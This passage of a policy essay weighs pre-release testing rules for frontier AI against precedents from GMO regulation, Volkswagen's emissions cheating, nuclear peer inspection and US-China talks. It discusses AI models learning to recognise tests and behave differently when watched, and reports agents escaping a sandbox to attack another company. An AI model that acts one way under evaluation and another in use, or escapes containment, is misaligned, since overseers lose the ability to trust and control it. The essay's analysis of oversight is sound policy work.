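AGS had also neglected to consult people living near the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that Monterey County residents quickly persuaded local officials to block the test. The company finally sprayed Frostban on a strawberry patch in another county in April 1987, and Lindow planted his treated potatoes five days later. No problems had appeared by the end of the Frostban test. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) reports that Lindow had waited nearly five years to release bacteria that almost everyone considered harmless.

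The delays encouraged companies to work around the rules. While the courts considered the engineered strains, both Lindow and AGS tested frost-retarding bacteria that they had altered by older methods. Using chemicals and radiation to cause mutations was less predictable than gene splicing but largely unregulated. Another company, Mycogen, killed its engineered microbes before spraying them, and the makers of two animal vaccines ran their tests abroad. Some of these choices may have been safer and others riskier, but the companies made them because the rules depended on the technique rather than the danger. A testing mandate that depends only on training compute could encourage similar workarounds.

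### From the laboratory to the market in steps

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) describes a "step by step" principle for genetically modified organisms. A developer starts with contained work, moves to field trials and only then applies to sell the product. The developer can reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the previous step suggests that the next one is safe. Field trials and sales both need an authority's consent, and the first consent to sell lasts for a fixed period. The developer must also monitor the organism after sales begin.

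The directive also counts giving an organism away as placing it on the market, but it exempts transfers for properly contained work. A similar definition for AI would cover free open-weight models while still letting outside evaluators receive a copy.

An AI version could begin in a sandbox, then move to limited internal use, access for a few vetted partners, and public access through the developer's own servers. The developer could publish the weights only after these stages. Anthropic voluntarily followed part of this sequence with Mythos Preview. A stepwise rule would stop a developer from going directly from a laboratory test to an open-weight release. It would not eliminate the danger, because hosting a model on the developer's servers cannot fully show what people will do once they can remove its safeguards.

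European rules have changed much more slowly than NIH's. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a new regulation for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. Plants equivalent to conventional ones will follow a simpler procedure (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Other gene-edited plants will remain under the rules for genetically modified organisms (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). This reform came 25 years after the directive and 14 years after scientists described CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing method. If an AI law took that long to revise, the models it regulated would be out of use for most of that time.

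### Cars that recognised the test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. When it detected one, it switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States, according to the Swiss university EPFL.

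Industrial Bio-Test had to falsify data to make dangerous chemicals look safe. Volkswagen's laboratory readings were genuine, so even a perfect audit of the test records would have missed the cheating. An AI model that recognises tests could cause the same problem.

The tests that exposed Volkswagen's fraud were meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, expected cars sold under the stricter American limits to prove this, and hired a research centre at West Virginia University to test them. The centre tested three cars in the laboratory and on Californian roads in spring 2013, according to its own timeline (CAFEE, 2019). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen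 vehicles* (2015).

The EPA's own checks had missed this for years. Carmakers did most of the testing of cars already in use, and the agency tested only a few dozen a year, in a laboratory.

The researchers delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that December, but California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), found that emissions were still too high. As CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains, every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets the emissions standards. CARB and the EPA said they would not approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy. Volkswagen's engineers admitted using the cheating software on 3 September 2015.

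Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, more than 1,400 times the highest fine in Illinois's AI law. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, including refunds, repairs and lawsuits. The prospect of punishment had not deterred Volkswagen, probably because it did not expect to get caught.

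Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. The EPA told carmakers that it would add checks to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment, although it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

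The AI equivalent of a road test is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 of 10,000 test runs and in 40 of 10,000 real tasks of the same kind. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the regulator would know that the tests were unrepresentative, even without knowing why.

This comparison would be harder to make for AI than for cars. The university's researchers could drive a Volkswagen without the company's permission, but only the developer has the records of how people use a model on its servers. A mandate would have to give evaluators a random sample of those records while protecting users' privacy. Investigators would also have less to find, because a model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. At Volkswagen, engineers had written the software and could eventually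 confess to it.

Time also matters more with AI than with cars. Volkswagen sold the affected cars for about six years before it confessed, including nearly 16 months after the researchers' report. Developers often replace an AI model within months, so the comparison would have to start as soon as people began using the model and continue with each new version.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

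In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Other operators realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that aims, in the words of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, "to promote excellence" instead of mere compliance with the law.

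INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, to watch people work at each plant and rate it. According to a 2011 presentation at CSIS, INPO keeps its reports confidential. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new managers or even a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but a review by senior executives strengthened its authority.

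Insurance gives companies another reason to cooperate. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every operator must help pay if an accident at any American plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of government nuclear regulation, calls this "a suicide pact" and argues that it led operators to create INPO. He is probably exaggerating, because in 1979 an operator had to pay at most $5 million per reactor and had more to lose from a public backlash. But Devanney also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and poor ratings can raise premiums. Since operators need insurance to keep their licences, in practice they have to join.

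INPO also has a regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules, as the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, noted in 1991. The regulator's power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

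### Did self-policing make reactors safer?

An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that radiation from American commercial reactors had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. But about 20 of those years came before INPO existed, so this safety record cannot show that INPO made a difference.

Trends in plant performance are better evidence. A typical American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* credits INPO's inspections and training with a key role in improving safety and reliability. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much. The NRC tightened its rules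 in the same period, operators gained experience, and every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare.

It has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage, which had developed over several years. Two sets of inspectors offer less protection than they seem to if both rely on the same company records. The two bodies also work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019).

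### Could AI developers police each other?

An AI version of INPO would be easier to set up than the original, which had to bring together dozens of utilities, because it could cover most frontier AI with five or six companies. Those companies also share some of the damage from an accident, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably lead to harsh laws for all of them.

Competition makes self-policing harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they gained no customers from each other's accidents and lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. An AI developer might win business from a rival in trouble. An engineer could also visit another utility's control room without learning much of commercial value, but a researcher from OpenAI could learn a great deal inside Anthropic. AI inspectors would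 therefore have to come from independent organisations such as METR.

AI is also harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays in one place and runs for decades, so inspectors can return every couple of years and see whether it has improved. A developer may release several models between two visits, and copies of an open-weight model may be running anywhere. INPO's inspectors knew from long experience what a well-run plant looked like, but nobody has comparable experience of running highly capable AI systems safely.

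Congress could recreate part of the financial incentive by making developers share liability. Suppose five developers each had to pay up to $5 billion towards the damage from an accident at any of them. The total of $25 billion would not cover the worst catastrophes, but each company would have a strong reason to insist that its rivals test properly. The law would need to stop the companies from deciding who belongs to the scheme, or they could use safety as an excuse to exclude a newcomer.

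The oil industry considered a similar model after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The co-chair of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster said any body based on INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). That condition would be harder to meet in AI, because frontier developers need no federal licence, whereas nuclear operators already needed one when they founded INPO. If an AI developer ignored its peers' inspectors, they could not count on a regulator with clear legal power to shut it down.

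## Could the United States and China apply the same tests?

A body like INPO could cover the American frontier developers, but probably not the Chinese ones, whose best models are only months behind. Putting both groups under one rule would require an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026, they had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to require any tests.

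### What the two governments have agreed

In 2025 the two countries mostly acted separately on AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Three days later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The United States and China came closer to applying the same tests in 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. He also said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. China is unlikely to accept a testing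 standard on those terms.

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore hold up work on safety. Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

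On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to addressing testing. But exchanging practices would not commit anyone to use them, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

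Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. Neither account mentions testing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries' AI dialogue next cover developers' duties before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

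The incident channel could still help if a test goes wrong. If an agent escaped from an American sandbox and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, China might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent that. However, OpenAI was slow to raise the alarm about the Hugging Face attack, and a government can't warn another about an escape it hasn't heard of. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. For a testing regime, that would mean practising on small incidents, and requiring developers to report them to their own government first.

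### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese developers have published less about dangerous abilities than leading American developers have. Three of them (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's most widely used models, did not. The four companies without substantive testing for dangerous abilities in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index were split evenly between China (DeepSeek and Zhipu) and the United States (Meta and xAI).

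DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. The tests mostly measured whether the model would refuse harmful requests, which reveals little about how much it could help someone build a weapon if it didn't refuse. China's mandatory filings emphasize content and don't cover that capability.

Chinese researchers know how to test for much the same dangers as Western evaluators do. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report on tests of American and Chinese models for cyber offence, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and other dangers. The two countries may therefore disagree more about who should see the results than about what to test.

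### A testing network without China

Government testers in several countries already work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

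The network's joint exercises have been modest. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. The second exercise, in 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin. The third tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

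The exercises were meant to improve methods, and no release depended on them. But they show that even friendly governments have to work hard to get comparable results. Two rivals would need such results before either could accuse the other of cheating.

China has no direct equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes but is a coalition of existing bodies. It could join an exercise with little risk to either side. The first two exercises used mainly open-weight models, so no developer would have to reveal anything that a Chinese tester couldn't already download.

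### Amodei's order of difficulty

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of his plan, after resident evaluators and an agreement among democracies. He also ranked the possible agreements with such governments by difficulty, as Huamani and Chan reported:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible.
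2. An agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves would be harder still.

A full pause would go further than any of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

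The ranking seems right about what governments would sign, but they may find it easy to break a treaty they readily signed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would have the same weakness. An agreement on testing would at least produce evidence, because each country could examine the other's models once they were public.

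Amodei compares a speed limit on AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. He argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast. The comparison is flawed because satellites could count missile silos but can't measure how much of a company's research its AI is doing. Testing before release is easier to check than a speed limit because a release is a public event.

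### Certify countries, build an agency or sign a treaty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In aviation, a country can similarly restrict flights by airlines whose home regulator falls below the international standard.

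Certification would suit rival countries because it would keep foreign inspectors out of most laboratories. The threat of a trade ban would probably persuade a small country to comply, but it is much less believable against China. So many Chinese products will soon involve AI in their design or manufacture that a ban would cut off much of the trade between the two largest economies. The United States would also struggle to get certified, because no federal rule requires a test.

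*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with the existing national institutes, which would run tests, develop their network and agree on safeguards at AI summits. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether countries complied and try out inspections of data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote access to the technology. Only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. The paper's fourth proposal is a joint allied AI project.

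This plan has better leverage than a general trade ban. Belfield says only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the leverage works only if China wants the chips and can earn them by complying. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thought it was many years behind. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Keeping them may be wise for other reasons, but it removes the main reward in Belfield's plan.

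A treaty would need rules for how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early. For a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell when they are met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

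These standards conflict. A fixed expiry date, for example, is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion. Finke recommends a treaty that combines the two. It would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so the other countries would have time to respond to a newcomer.

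Withdrawing from a treaty on testing would be less dangerous than withdrawing from a cap on training. A country that left a training cap could gain a large advantage, while leaving a testing treaty would save its developers only a few weeks per model. The notice period for withdrawal could therefore be short. A fixed term of perhaps two years would suit testing better than a permanent treaty, because the tests will go out of date.

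### Testing at home to a common protocol

Tests between rivals raise four problems that a domestic mandate mostly avoids. A good test of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon contains knowledge that no government wants to give away. A foreign inspector with access to the weights might steal them. A rival's military could learn from detailed results what the model can do. Neither government has much reason to believe the other's evaluators.

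The two countries could avoid most of the first three problems if each tested its own developers' models at home:

1. The governments agree which dangers to test for, how much computing power and which tools the model gets, how strict the sandbox must be, and what records to keep.
2. Each government writes its own questions about weapons and keeps them secret.
3. Before a release, the home government's evaluators run the tests. They send the other government a fingerprint of the model and a statement that it met the agreed standard, but no scores.
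4. After the release, the other government tests the public version with its own questions and asks for an explanation if the result looks very different.

Neither country would send the other its secret test questions or model weights. The statement would still reveal a little, since a long delay before a release suggests that the tests found a problem.

Trust in the evaluators is the hardest problem. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The finding may well be accurate, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad and restricts China's access to chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect it of looking for faults in Chinese models, and American officials would suspect a Chinese evaluator of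 overlooking them.

The United States and China could compare their secret tests by each running its own on the same five open-weight models and ranking them. Matching rankings would suggest that the tests measured something similar, because the rankings from two unrelated tests would match by chance only once in 120 times. But rankings could also match because a generally stronger model tends to score higher on every test, so the evaluators would need to include models of similar overall strength that differ in, say, their knowledge of biology. Even then, the trial would show only that each country was able to test properly, and either might still test less rigorously when its own best model was at stake.

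Checking models after release would also be easier for the United States than for China. American evaluators can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do. Chinese evaluators can reach most leading American models only with their safeguards in place, if at all, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. China would therefore have to take more on trust. One remedy would be to let Chinese evaluators question a version with reduced safeguards at a supervised site in a third country such as Singapore, without access to the weights. American officials might refuse even that, because the evaluators could learn a good deal about the model from its answers.

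Under any such scheme, neither side would see models that the other used only internally or for its military. A government could also write easy questions or quietly approve a model that had failed. If the model were open-weight, the other side would probably find out, but only after anyone could download it. The OECD's system for chemicals deals with dishonest or careless testing by letting foreign experts evaluate each country's inspectors, but neither government is likely to allow that for tests that concern weapons.

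A common protocol could also favour one country's business model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, whereas the leading American ones mostly sell access. A test that gives credit for safeguards would therefore favour American systems, and China might see it as an attempt to damage its companies. The two countries could postpone that argument by agreeing first on narrow tests of ability and leaving each government to decide which results justify a release.

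### Can the United States afford to go first?

Opponents of slowing down think American restraint would be reckless if China didn't match it. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump's view that winning the race matters most. Bessent argues more specifically that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also says that China would not be negotiating if it were in the lead. This adds another reason to stay ahead, since a country that falls behind may lose its influence over the rules.

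How much delay from testing the United States can accept depends on the size of its lead over China, and estimates vary. Finke uses a figure of about seven months. According to the Miami Herald, Bessent put the lead at three to six months when he praised Anthropic's Mythos, but IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reports that in May he said China was "trailing substantially". These estimates describe general ability, and the lead may be much smaller for a particular dangerous capability. When Anthropic tested whether other models could write the exploit that led the government to restrict Fable 5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 succeeded.

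How much testing shortens the American lead depends on what developers may do with a model during the tests. Suppose tests delay every American release by a month, but developers can still use each model internally to build the next one. Every release then comes a month later than it would have, so a seven-month lead in public models falls to six months and stays there.

Delays add up if the tests also hold up work on the next model. If each version were delayed by two weeks, a seven-month lead would last about 15 versions and a three-month lead six or seven. Anthropic has recently released a new version of its top model about every two and a half months. At that pace, the longer lead would disappear in about three years and the shorter one in less than a year and a half, if China did not slow down. A strict test before internal use therefore reduces the lead more than a test before release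 does, and should be as short as evaluators can safely make it.

These calculations may overstate the loss, because Chinese developers learn partly from American releases. If they train on the answers of American models, as Anthropic has accused some of doing, a later American release delays them too. But testing would delay a release by more than a few weeks if the model failed and took months to fix. The government would then have to choose between safety and its lead, and it could not make that choice from an estimate of the average delay.

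Amodei thinks a slowdown is feasible. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make them safer. But a year is longer than every estimate of the American lead given here, so a delay of that length would need either China's participation or export controls strong enough to slow China down. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, because both a shared limit on the pace of development and tight export controls would help a company that is already ahead. His argument is stronger for a month of testing than for a year of slower progress.

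The spread of Chinese open-weight models limits what American testing can achieve. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it, and the figures are more than a year old. Still, they suggest that once a Chinese developer releases an open model with a dangerous ability, people everywhere will have access to it, whatever American law requires.

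That is a reason to use any American lead to strengthen defences before an open-weight model catches up. Congress could also allow a shorter test for an American model when an equally capable open-weight model is already public, since delaying the American model would then protect few people. Evaluators would have to confirm that the two models are equal in the dangerous ability, or developers would use every new Chinese release as an excuse to skip the full test.
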